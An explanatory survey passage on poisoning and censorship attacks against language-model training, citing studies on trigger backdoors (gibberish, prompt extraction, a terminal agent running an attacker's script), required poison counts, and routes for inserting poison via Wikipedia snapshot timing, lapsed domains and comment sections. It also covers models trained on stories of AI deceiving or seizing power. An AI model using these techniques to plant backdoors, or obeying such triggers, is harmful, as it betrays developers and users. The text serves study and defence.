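# Poisoning and censorship attacks on the pretraining and post-training of language models

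## The two phases of training and the two kinds of attack

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Sampling from those probabilities repeatedly produces sentences, answers or computer code. The model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts to fit a large body of example text. Someone who changes that text can therefore change the model without touching the developer's code. In a poisoning attack, an adversary adds or alters training data so that the model acquires a behaviour or belief the adversary wants. In a censorship attack, the adversary manipulates the data so that the model withholds something or never learns it.

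Developers train a language model in two phases. Pretraining teaches it language and a great deal of knowledge, and post-training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. An adversary can attack either phase. Most companies do not publish their training data, so the fullest account of what each phase contains comes from *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, released along with their training data.

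### Pretraining

Pretraining needs no labels, because the correct answer for each prediction is the next token in the text. The procedure compares the model's prediction with that token and adjusts the weights slightly to make the token more probable. Olmo 3's pretraining used 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents. Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 76.1% of the tokens, academic PDFs 13.6% and code 6.9%. Mathematical pages, scientific papers and Wikipedia made up the rest.

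Anyone who puts text on the web can contribute to such a corpus, and software does nearly all the checking. Ettinger and colleagues started from 252.6 billion web documents. Simple rules (a blocklist of addresses, limits on length, tests for repetition and for English) cut those to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A small classifier then gave every document a quality score, and the team repeated the best ones up to seven times. None of these steps checks whether a document is true, who wrote it, or why. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes corpora of this size as to some degree unverifiable, since no staff could read them.

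Olmo 3 also has an intermediate stage, midtraining, which blurs the line between the two phases. It uses 100 billion tokens of selected text, of which about 14 billion are instruction examples and reasoning traces typical of post-training. During this stage, the smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, rose from 23.5 to 59.8 on a composite of mathematics benchmarks. A "base model", the product of pretraining, may therefore have already seen plenty of assistant-style data, and a contaminated instruction dataset could enter its training before post-training begins.

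### Post-training

Most post-training recipes begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example prompts paired with the desired responses. The version of Olmo 3 that reasons step by step used about 2.27 million such pairs.

Preference training instead uses comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a judgement of which response is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements, and then adjusts the language model to produce responses that score well, often with an algorithm called PPO. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Olmo 3's developers used DPO with 200,000 prompts.

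A newer kind of training, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, replaces the judgement with a program that compares an answer with the known solution or runs the model's code against tests. Olmo 3 had roughly 100,000 prompts for its reinforcement learning, most of them checkable in this way. The algorithm samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more probable. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, there is no better answer to reinforce, so Ettinger and colleagues discard the group. The model therefore learns nothing from a task it never gets right, which matters for whether post-training can add abilities.

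The steps and their order vary between models, so "after post-training" can mean quite different things in two experiments. *OLMo 2*, the previous generation, went from SFT to DPO to reinforcement learning. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares six open base models with their post-trained versions, includes Apertus 1.5, whose developers put reinforcement learning before DPO and added a final alignment stage. One variant of Olmo 3 goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no SFT.

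The reasoning and responses in Olmo 3's SFT data were written by other language models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, rather than by paid annotators. For the preference pairs, the team took the better response from a large Qwen model and the worse one from a much smaller Qwen model, so nobody had to judge the pair. Programs did most of the checking here too, by running test cases and filtering, and staff tested the candidate models with an informal set of questions. Zhang and colleagues write that companies often verify their alignment data by hand and curate it heavily, which would make it harder for an attacker to reach than the web. That may be true of companies, but Olmo 3's open recipe draws on sixteen collections of prompts, most of which other projects had already published, and its defences are largely automatic. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges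 in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, write that pretraining, instruction tuning and RLHF all draw on partly untrusted sources, either the internet or crowdworkers.

The difference in size is easier to establish. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion tokens for the post-training of the Olmo 3 family, which makes pretraining about 130 times larger. For another open model, it gives 37.5 billion tokens of post-training and 8 trillion of pretraining, a ratio above 200. An attacker who adds a fixed number of poisoned examples therefore controls a larger proportion of the data in post-training. A thousand poisoned examples would form 0.04% of Olmo 3's SFT data, while a thousand poisoned documents would form less than 0.00003% of the documents in its pretraining corpus. This proportion is the poison rate, and the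 number of poisoned examples or documents is the poison count. Studies sometimes report one and sometimes the other, and a fixed count becomes a smaller rate as the corpus grows.

### Four combinations

The meaning of "poisoning" is fairly stable. Anwar and colleagues describe it as perturbing training data to introduce specific vulnerabilities. Zhang and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include poison that shifts a model's beliefs for every user. Poisoning implies intent, so the term does not cover accidental damage. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the alignment stage as both a defence and a target, and notes that ordinary fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can also weaken a model's refusals.

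"Censorship attack" has no settled definition. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) defines censorship as the suppression of content deemed objectionable, harmful or politically sensitive, which would cover most safety training. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, separates "global" censorship, where all the models compared refuse a topic, from "local" censorship, where only the model under study does. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) distinguishes hard censorship, an explicit refusal, from soft censorship, an answer that omits something essential. All three papers define censorship by the output. The third even counts an error message from the application as a refusal, although a separate filter may have produced it without involving the model's weights. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025)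 starts from the training data instead, and uses "targeted censorship" to describe an attacker teaching a model to refuse a harmless topic.

For attacks on training, it is more useful to define censorship by the change to the data, which can be either omission or induced refusal. Omission removes material from the pretraining corpus so that the model does not learn it. This is different from the gaps in a model's answers that count as soft censorship. Induced refusal adds post-training examples that teach the model to decline a topic it could answer. Judged only by the change to the data, induced refusal is a kind of poisoning, since the attacker plants examples. It differs from other poisoning in that the examples teach the model not to answer.

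| Attack | Change to the data | Possible aim | Who could plausibly do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted content in the corpus | New or altered documents among the pretraining text | A false belief, a preference for a product, a hidden behaviour | Anyone who can post on the web; a company or state with many sites; the developer |
| Planted examples in post-training | New or altered responses or preference judgements | Harmful compliance, a biased answer, a hidden behaviour | A data contractor or annotator; the publisher of a dataset or adapter; the developer |
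| Omission from the corpus | Fewer or no documents on a subject | Ignorance of the subject | The developer; a state that directs the developer or clears the subject from the web |
| Induced refusal in post-training | Prompts on a chosen topic paired with refusals | Silence on the topic | The developer, perhaps under a state's orders; a data contractor; the publisher of a dataset or adapter |

A developer can also delete examples from post-training data. For example, Ettinger and colleagues filtered out responses whose reasoning showed "Chinese political values", which the models that wrote the responses had presumably learned in their own training. Deleting post-training data mostly affects how the model responds, since the model keeps what it learned in pretraining.

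Developers routinely carry out both censorship operations for reasons that few people would call censorship. *DETER* (2026), a study of tamper resistance in models, describes the standard way to filter a corpus for safety. A scorer ranks documents by how much they concern a target domain, and the developer removes the highest-ranked ones until a chosen fraction of all tokens is gone. If the target were a political event instead of a dangerous technology, the same procedure would be censorship by omission. About 4% of Olmo 3's SFT examples come from safety datasets, which are partly meant to teach the model when to decline, and this method does not depend on the topic either. This overlap is central to *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), which argues that alignment methods serve a censor as well as they serve a safety team. The paper proposes calling an intervention misuse at least when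 it violates internationally recognized human rights, or when it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users. Both tests concern an intervention's purpose and its effect on people, so inspecting the data or the weights would not settle either one. The second test also leaves a good deal of room for dispute about ordinary commercial choices.

Who could plausibly carry out an attack depends on the access it requires. Planting web content is open to the most people, though how much of a corpus one person can reach depends on how the corpus is put together. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in time for the periodic copies that developers download. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the text in an earlier OLMo corpus, and they estimate that such tampering could reach up to 0.27% of all the training data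 in that corpus. Wikipedia supplies only 0.04% of Olmo 3's tokens, so the same tampering would reach about 0.003% of them, leaving aside copies of articles elsewhere on the web. The planted text must also be online when the data is collected, which for Olmo 3's copy of Wikipedia was March 2023.

Omission is at the other extreme. Ball and Hackemann judge that only well-resourced actors with access to the whole training pipeline can filter a corpus and retrain on it. An outsider cannot delete other people's documents from a developer's servers, but site owners can keep their own from being collected. For example, the crawler that gathered Olmo 3's PDFs obeyed robots.txt, the file site owners use to turn crawlers away. A state can do much more by removing a subject from a country's public web before anyone collects the data.

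Post-training lies between these. A contractor or a dataset's publisher must slip examples into a training run that someone else controls. The publisher of an adapter, a small set of extra weights that customizes an existing model, controls the entire run and only has to persuade people to download the result. Al Mamun and colleagues assume an adapter publisher with modest hardware, who mixes about 1,500 purpose-made examples with about 8,500 from public datasets and uploads the adapter to a sharing platform. They also consider federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model on their own private data and submit only the weight changes, so one dishonest participant can poison its contribution unseen.

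### Backdoors, success rates and repeated sampling

Many poisoning attacks plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger is usually an odd string of characters that no ordinary user would type, so a developer running standard tests may see nothing wrong. Other poisoning attacks have no trigger and affect everyone who asks about the targeted subject.

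The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test prompts on which the planted behaviour appears. It means little without the same figure for an unpoisoned model, which will also comply with some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones. An effect is persistent if it is still measurable after later training on clean data. Zhang and colleagues found that some pretraining poison survives alignment. They count an attack as persistent if the poisoned model still differs measurably from an unpoisoned one after SFT and DPO. This threshold is deliberately low, so a persistent effect can be much weaker than the original one.

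Success on difficult tasks needs another measure, because a model's output varies from sample to sample. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers succeeds. If each answer to a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem in 2% of samples, its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@100 is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A user who asks once would conclude that the model cannot solve the problem, but one who asks a hundred times would probably see it solved. If later training raises the single-sample rate from 2% to 80%, it may only have made an existing ability reliable. Researchers call this elicitation, as opposed to teaching a new ability.

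The formula applies to one problem at a time. A model that always solves two problems in a hundred and never solves the other 98 also averages 2% on a single sample, but its average pass@100 is still 2%. Pass@k is not useful where guessing works, because sixteen random guesses at a question with four options include the right one 99% of the time.

### Capability, knowledge and disposition

A capability is the ability to do a kind of task, such as translating from French or writing a program that runs. A piece of knowledge is more specific, such as the date of a treaty. A disposition is a tendency to use or withhold either one, and refusal is the clearest example. These categories overlap, since most tasks require some facts, but the attacks differ in which of the three they change. Omission targets knowledge and the capabilities that depend on it, while induced refusal targets dispositions.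 Planted documents can change knowledge by teaching a falsehood, or dispositions by instilling a habit.

Evidence about one of the three is often poor evidence about the others. A model that declines to discuss an event may still contain detailed information about it. If a model answers wrongly, it may lack the right answer, or it may give that answer a low probability, so that it would appear in a hundred samples but not in one or two. Ball and Hackemann expect information that is absent from pretraining to remain unavailable unless later training or the user's prompt supplies it. They describe changes made in post-training as shallower and reversible by further training.

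Further training is also one way to tell which case applies. *DETER* measures how much fine-tuning on the target domain an adversary needs before the model's prediction error there falls to that of a reference model pretrained on the unfiltered corpus. Quick recovery suggests that much of the knowledge was still present. But fine-tuning on the missing subject also teaches it, so a recovered answer could be newly learned. To show that the model already knew the answer, an experimenter has to fine-tune on material that does not contain it.

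## Experiments that poison the pretraining corpus

Because pretraining is expensive, most experiments on poisoned language models have instead fine-tuned a finished model on bad examples. Zhang and colleagues say they were the first to poison the pretraining text itself and follow the effect through post-training. They used the code and data of OLMo, the first generation of the family that includes Olmo 3, to train models of five sizes between 0.6 and 7 billion parameters. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the full corpus. In most of the experiments, 0.1% of those tokens were poison, scattered at random. The researchers then trained the models on clean data with SFT and DPO.

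The poison consisted of simulated chats between a user and an assistant. An outside attacker would not know how the developer marks each speaker's turn, so the team used the chat formats of five other models, not OLMo's.

### Four attacks at one poison rate

The simplest attack taught the model to answer with random characters whenever a prompt contained a trigger. A publisher might put such a trigger in its pages to stop chatbots from using them. Zhang and colleagues scored the answers by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to another model. They counted an answer as gibberish if its perplexity was above 100, which roughly means the average token had a probability below 1%. After SFT and DPO, the poisoned models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts with the trigger. Without the trigger, their answers scored the same as a clean model's.

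Another attack made the model repeat its own prompt when the trigger appeared, which could expose the confidential instructions that companies place before a user's question. For comparison, the team tried to extract the same text from clean models with a handwritten request. The backdoor extracted slightly less than the handwritten request at the smallest model size and more at larger sizes.

The belief attack had no trigger. Zhang and colleagues chose 50 pairs of rival products and 50 factual comparisons, such as which of two rivers is longer, and wrote chats that always favoured one side, which in the factual comparisons was the false one. After post-training, the poisoned models leaned towards the attacker's side on phrasings that were not in the poison. The test compared the probabilities of two opposite answers. Because a small change can reverse the result, this test detects weaker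 effects than counting false answers in ordinary conversation would.

The fourth attack failed. It was meant to create a trigger that unlocks harmful requests, but after post-training the poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than clean ones. The trigger still had an effect, since the models often broke down into incoherent text when it was present. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their briefly trained models were too weak to combine the planted pattern with a coherent answer, so the failure may not carry over to better models. Post-training may also have opposed this attack more directly than the others. Safety examples teach a model to refuse harmful requests, while nothing in a normal post-training set concerns random characters after an odd string. (*Sleeper Agents*, an earlier experiment, found backdoors that survived safety training, but its team had planted them by fine-tuning.)

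The team then repeated the gibberish attack with less poison. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%. The effect was still clear at 0.001%, which is one million tokens out of 100 billion, but not at 0.0001%.

### Counting documents instead of percentages

All of these models trained on the same amount of text, so a lower poison rate always meant a lower poison count, and the experiment could not show whether the rate or the count matters. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using a computing budget well. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They tested each of these eight set-ups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned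 documents and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The attack again trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues added the trigger to 300 test prompts and measured how much the perplexity of the output rose, counting a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100, the attack did not succeed.

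The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the poison rate for the largest model is easy to work out:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016% of the training data

The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-parameter model. The rate for the larger model was less than a twentieth of this, but the outcome hardly changed. Souly and colleagues point to two opposing effects. A larger model trains on more clean text, which dilutes the poison, but it also learns more from each example. If these effects continue to balance, large models will become easier to poison as corpora grow, because the attacker will have more places to put the same number of documents.

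The result agrees fairly well with the earlier one. Souly and colleagues place the threshold for gibberish between 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and 420,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues place it between 100,000 and one million tokens, although only they measured it after post-training.

Souly and colleagues also tested a trigger that makes the model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through its training. They varied the poison rate between 0.1% and 5%, and the attack success rate (ASR) again depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples. Packing more poison into each training batch somewhat raised the number required, perhaps because the model updates its weights once per batch and needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour. When batches contained only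 poison, a high ASR took about four batches of 1,024 sequences, or roughly 4,100 poisoned samples, whether the poisoning happened early in Pythia's training, halfway through or near the end. The number required therefore stays nearly constant as clean data grows, but it is not always 250.

When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps (about 3.6 billion tokens at Pythia's batch size), the backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) slowly declined. Three backdoors that had all started near 100% weakened at different speeds, depending on how the poison had been arranged, but the researchers don't draw a general rule from three cases. In a separate run from the end of Pythia's training, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so most of the loss came early and some of the effect remained. Clean training also stopped strings that merely resembled the trigger from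 setting off the backdoor. An attacker whose documents appear early in training might therefore end up with a weaker backdoor that is harder to find.

Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor far more. As a stand-in for safety training, the team fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the ASR fell almost to zero, whether or not the model had first learned to follow instructions. This test favours the defender, because the examples directly oppose the planted behaviour and a real developer would not usually know what to oppose. Harmful compliance is an exception, because every developer trains against it, and Zhang and colleagues saw their backdoor fail in that case too. The 250 documents are enough to plant a gibberish backdoor in a base model, but Souly and colleagues did not post-train the 72 models, and they write that they have not demonstrated an end-to-end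 attack.

### Backdoors in command-line agents

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, did follow an attack to the end, and with a more dangerous behaviour. Their models are agents that write terminal commands. The attack trained them to write a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server, so the attacker could change the script long after training.

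The team trained models with the Qwen3 architecture from scratch at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text with 0.1% poison. The post-training data was clean. SFT used a mixture of terminal tasks, general instructions and safety examples. DPO used about 9,400 safety comparisons, and reinforcement learning used 200 terminal tasks that a program could check.

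Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of trigger. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page or support ticket. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which the victim's own request might well include. They also compared two kinds of poisoned document. Demonstrations were transcripts in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. Declarations were ordinary-looking technical texts, such as changelogs or forum answers, that stated the connection between trigger and command as fact.

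The table gives pass@32 after all three stages of post-training, averaged over three training runs. An answer counts as a success if it contains the command.

| Model size | Declarations, file-path trigger | Declarations, rare trigger | Demonstrations, file-path trigger | Demonstrations, rare trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
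| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% | 3.2% | 0.0% |

Declarations do much better, which is surprising because a demonstration looks more like the situation in which the agent will later act. Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a pattern of response, which clean post-training overwrites with thousands of normal responses in similar situations, while a declaration teaches something closer to a belief about what the situation calls for. Post-training shows the model how to use a terminal without contradicting that belief, so the model can still draw on it in a chat format that the poison never contained. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate this effect. The declarations came in 50 writing styles and the demonstrations in 20, so some of the gap may be due to variety. Declarations are also harder to filter, because they contain no chat transcript that a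 program could search for.

The results at each stage of training fit the explanation. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the file-path backdoor appeared on only 2.9% of prompts after pretraining but on 55.9% after clean SFT. The first rate was low because the base model had not yet learned the agent's format. DPO and reinforcement learning had little further effect. A developer who tested only the base model could easily have missed the backdoor.

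Pass@32 suits an attacker who gets many attempts, but it makes the attack look more reliable than it is. On a single sample, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command 50.9% of the time with the file-path trigger and 1.8% of the time with the rare one. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance, the rare trigger would succeed within 32 samples about 44% of the time, but the measured figure was 10.5%. The rare trigger must therefore work fairly often on a small group of prompts and almost never on the rest.

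The controls are convincing. Clean models never produced the command, and after post-training the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger. File paths that had not appeared in the poison worked as well as those that had. At 4 billion parameters, general benchmark scores were 58.5% for poisoned models and 58.3% for the clean one. The rise with model size is less certain than the averages suggest, because only three sizes were tested and the runs varied widely. At 1.7 billion parameters, the file-path result ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

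### Why 250 documents can be enough or far too few

Hu and colleagues also reduced the amount of poison, and their results seem hard to reconcile with a near-constant count of 250. In the table below, their figures are pass@32 after post-training, each from a single run at 4 billion parameters. The token counts follow from the poison rates.

| Study | Behaviour and trigger | Documents | Poisoned tokens | Poison rate | Result |
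|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish, 13-billion-parameter base model | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Succeeds |
| Hu and colleagues | Command, file-path trigger | 250 | 50,000 | 0.00005% | 0.0% |
| Hu and colleagues | Command, rare trigger | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| Hu and colleagues | Command, rare trigger | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Hu and colleagues | Command, rare trigger | about 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | 20.0% |

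Souly and colleagues kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while the corpus grew. In the runs with the rare trigger, Hu and colleagues kept the corpus fixed and removed poisoned documents, so the count and the rate fell together. The steep losses therefore do not show that the rate matters. The results would look the same if this behaviour needed a constant number of poisoned documents, somewhere between 50,000 and 500,000.

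The planted behaviours also differ greatly in difficulty. Any random characters count as gibberish, so the model only has to stop writing normally. To succeed in the agent experiment, it must reproduce one exact web address inside a working command, in an unfamiliar chat format, after three stages of clean training. Document length explains less of the difference in results. The declarations averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contain much less poison than 250 gibberish documents. But 2,500 declarations contain slightly more poison than those 250 gibberish documents, and they still produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts.

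A better test of a constant count would plant the same number of declarations in corpora of different sizes. Hu and colleagues did three such runs, each with 50,000 documents and the rare trigger. The pass@32 was 0.6% for the smallest model on 15 billion tokens, 20.8% for the middle one on 40 billion and 0.8% for the largest on 100 billion. These results support neither a constant count nor a constant rate. They are probably mostly noise, because the 20.8% is more than double the middle model's best result with ten times as many documents. For now, there is good evidence that the number of documents needed stays nearly constant for gibberish in base models and for switching languages. Nobody has shown this for a behaviour as specific as the agent's command, and there is no single number of documents below which a developer could feel safe.

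### Getting text into the corpus

All of these experiments begin with the poison already in the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied how it could get there. One route is through Wikipedia's snapshots, the periodic copies that developers download. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, so a randomly timed edit would rarely be online when a snapshot is made. But the snapshot software copies articles in a documented order, so an attacker can predict to the minute when it will reach a given page. An edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer later reverts it. Carlini and colleagues recommend that Wikipedia randomize the order, or hold edits back for a while and apply moderators' corrections before copying.

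They also found that some datasets, mostly of captioned images, consist only of lists of web addresses. When a listed domain's registration lapses, anyone can buy the domain and serve different content to everyone who downloads the dataset later. Controlling 0.01% of the images in either of two large collections would have cost $60. Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each file prevents this, and six of the ten datasets they examined adopted such checks. The weakness matters less for text because Common Crawl stores the pages it collects, so a later change of owner does not alter its copy.

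The threat from tampering with Wikipedia depends on whether the number of poisoned tokens or their share of the corpus matters. Such tampering might reach 0.003% of Olmo 3's tokens, far below the 0.1% poisoned in most of the experiments above. But that is still about 150 million tokens, more than 350 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish.

Most pretraining text comes from the wider web, where an attacker has no snapshot schedule to exploit. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at comment sections, where a stranger can add text to someone else's page. Their method, HalfLife, estimates the chance that a planted comment ends up in a training corpus by multiplying three probabilities:

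0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The first number is the share of pages with comments, from a sample of about 182,000 pages in Common Crawl. The second is the share of planted comments that remained after software extracted a page's plain text. The third is the share of those pages that passed the filters used for Olmo 3's corpus. Of these pages, 28.8% passed rules on features such as length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed the language filters, and 47.1% of the rest passed the quality classifier. Graf and colleagues replaced existing comments in archived pages with short questions and answers. They tested the posting itself on sites they had set up, and posted nothing on real websites. Pages with the planted comments passed the filters slightly less often than pages with the original ones (5.5% against 7.2%), but the team does not consider the difference significant.

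At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the corpus would have to try about 190,000, most of them without comments. Automated posting could manage this, but 190,000 is probably too low. A page with comments may not accept new ones from strangers. In the team's larger survey of comment platforms, only about 23% of such pages had a form that needed no account, which would reduce the rate from 0.13% to about 0.03%. The target of 250 is also too low. It comes from documents that averaged 1,680 tokens, while a planted comment had about 37 words, so 250 comments would contain roughly one thirty-fourth as much poison.

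In the same analysis, Graf and colleagues ruled out online advertising as a poisoning route. They examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text adverts, because adverts load only when a browser runs the page's code. Even in a full browser, most adverts sit in separate frames that a crawler does not read as part of the page.

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues applied such a rewrite to the four attacks of Zhang and colleagues. The gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, the repeated prompts in 1.0%, and the biased claims in 65.3%. For the jailbreak attack, the harmful answers mostly survived, but the trigger survived in only 6.7% of documents. Rewriting thus removes the attacks that had the strongest effect on models but leaves most of the biased claims. Graf and colleagues did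 not test declarations like those of Hu and colleagues. A rewrite might damage these because, although they are also prose, they depend on an exact address and sometimes an exact trigger.

### What happens to planted opinions

Graf and colleagues then tested the effect of biased claims, because these are the poison most likely to reach a corpus. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing short passages that favoured one of two rivals, such as one aircraft manufacturer over another. With 0.1% poison, the share of comparisons in which the base models preferred the attacker's choice rose by 19 to 21 percentage points at every size. After clean SFT, the shift was 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. When the passages had no labels marking question and answer, the largest model showed no shift towards the attacker's choice.

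This trend is the opposite of the one in the agent experiments, where larger models retained more of the poison. It also makes the belief attack look weaker than in the work of Zhang and colleagues, who found a consistent bias after SFT and DPO in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Repetition may explain part of the difference. Graf and colleagues used 40 short passages for each pair of rivals, so at the highest rate each passage must have recurred thousands of times, whereas the agent poison was deliberately varied. A model may memorize repeated sentences without developing a general bias. The opinion tests also used only 20 held-out comparisons for each of three pairs of rivals, so a shift of two or three points could be noise. The effect of model size therefore seems to depend on the type of poison, but the evidence on opinions is limited.

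### Poison that never shows the target behaviour

In all the attacks so far, the planted documents contain or describe the behaviour that the attacker wants, so a defender can look for it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models to give a secret response to a secret prompt when neither appeared in the training data. They used an optimization method that calculates how changes to a text would affect a model's training, and searched for texts that would push a model towards the secret response when it trained on them. Poisoning less than 0.005% of the tokens was enough, and it did not lower the models' benchmark scores.

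Bouaziz and colleagues present this mainly as a way to protect data. The owner of a dataset could add such texts and later query a suspect model with the secret prompt. In their tests, the probability of a correct response by chance was below 10⁻⁵⁵, so a match would be strong evidence that the model had trained on the dataset. The same technique would help an attacker, because a search of the corpus for the trigger or the planted response would find nothing. Learning an arbitrary secret is very different from learning to run a harmful command, so the danger depends on how well the method can teach behaviours that are useful to an attacker.

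### Ordinary text about AI

Pretraining text can also change a model's dispositions when nobody intends an attack. The web contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model that is told it is an AI assistant might draw on them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other.

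The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable action. The synthetic documents described situations similar to 2,671 of them. On these, the base model trained on ordinary text chose the unacceptable action 45% of the time. The rate was 31% when the training text left out discussion of AI, 51% when it included added stories of bad behaviour, and 9% when it included added stories of good behaviour. On the other scenarios, for which the team had written no documents, the good stories reduced the rate from 40% to 6%, but the bad stories had no effect.

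Since each question has two options, guessing would give 50%. The 45% and 51% may therefore reflect no clear preference rather than an inclination to misbehave. The stronger evidence comes from the two models that moved well below 50%. The error bars cover different wordings of the prompt, not repeated training runs, so they do not show how much two identically trained models would differ.

The four models then went through the same SFT and DPO, but the benefit of the added good examples persisted. With a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text chose the unacceptable action 34% of the time, and the model with added good examples 9% of the time. More surprisingly, the model with added bad examples ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which has seen a lot of bad behaviour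 represents it more distinctly, so post-training can target it more easily. They also report that some other ways of adding the documents do leave a lasting increase in bad choices.

An attacker therefore cannot assume that more bad examples in the corpus will produce a worse assistant. The synthetic documents also came to about 5.5 billion tokens, some 13,000 times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed. Most outsiders could not add that much text, but a developer, or a state that controlled the developer, could do so easily.

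### The distance to production models

The largest model in any of these experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the largest to go through post-training had 7 billion. Hu and colleagues expect the danger to be at least as great in much larger leading models, because attack success kept rising with model size in their tests. After SFT, however, the planted opinions were weaker in larger models, so this extrapolation is justified only for some kinds of poison.

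Relative to model size, the experiments used far less training data than a production model such as Olmo 3. Souly and colleagues varied the clean data between 10 and 40 tokens per parameter, while a 7-billion-parameter model trained on all of Olmo 3's corpus would have nearly 850. The number of poisoned documents an attack needs could stay constant even at that ratio, but no experiment has come close to testing it. Production models also often go through midtraining on selected text, which might weaken a backdoor that an outsider has planted in the web data. The clean training that partly weakened the German backdoor used about 3.6 billion tokens, compared with 100 billion in Olmo 3's midtraining. Only Tice and colleagues included a midtraining stage, and they added their synthetic documents to it too.

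The backdoors also produce simple behaviours: random characters, a copied prompt, another language or a fixed command. An attacker might prefer a coding agent that inserts a different subtle flaw into each program it edits, which requires judgement about the program as well as recall. Hu and colleagues leave open whether pretraining poison can plant such behaviour.

The companies that train the largest models could answer some of these questions. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers add harmless backdoors to their own large training runs, at several poison rates, and check which survive in the finished model.

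## Experiments that poison instruction and preference data

Text planted on the web affects a chatbot only if what the model learned from it lasts through several rounds of clean training and carries over into conversation. Examples planted in post-training data can affect the chatbot more easily because they already have the form of a request and an answer, and less training follows them. How they affect the model depends on the post-training step that uses them.

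### How a planted example changes the model

In the notation of Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, SFT minimizes

−log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to response y after prompt x. A poisoned example pairs a prompt containing the trigger with the response the attacker wants, and training on it makes that response more probable. Clean examples counteract this only to the extent that the model treats prompts with and without the trigger alike.

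In preference data, the attacker adds the trigger to a prompt and swaps the labels, so that the harmful response counts as the better one. In RLHF this corrupts the reward model, which learns its scores r by minimizing

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

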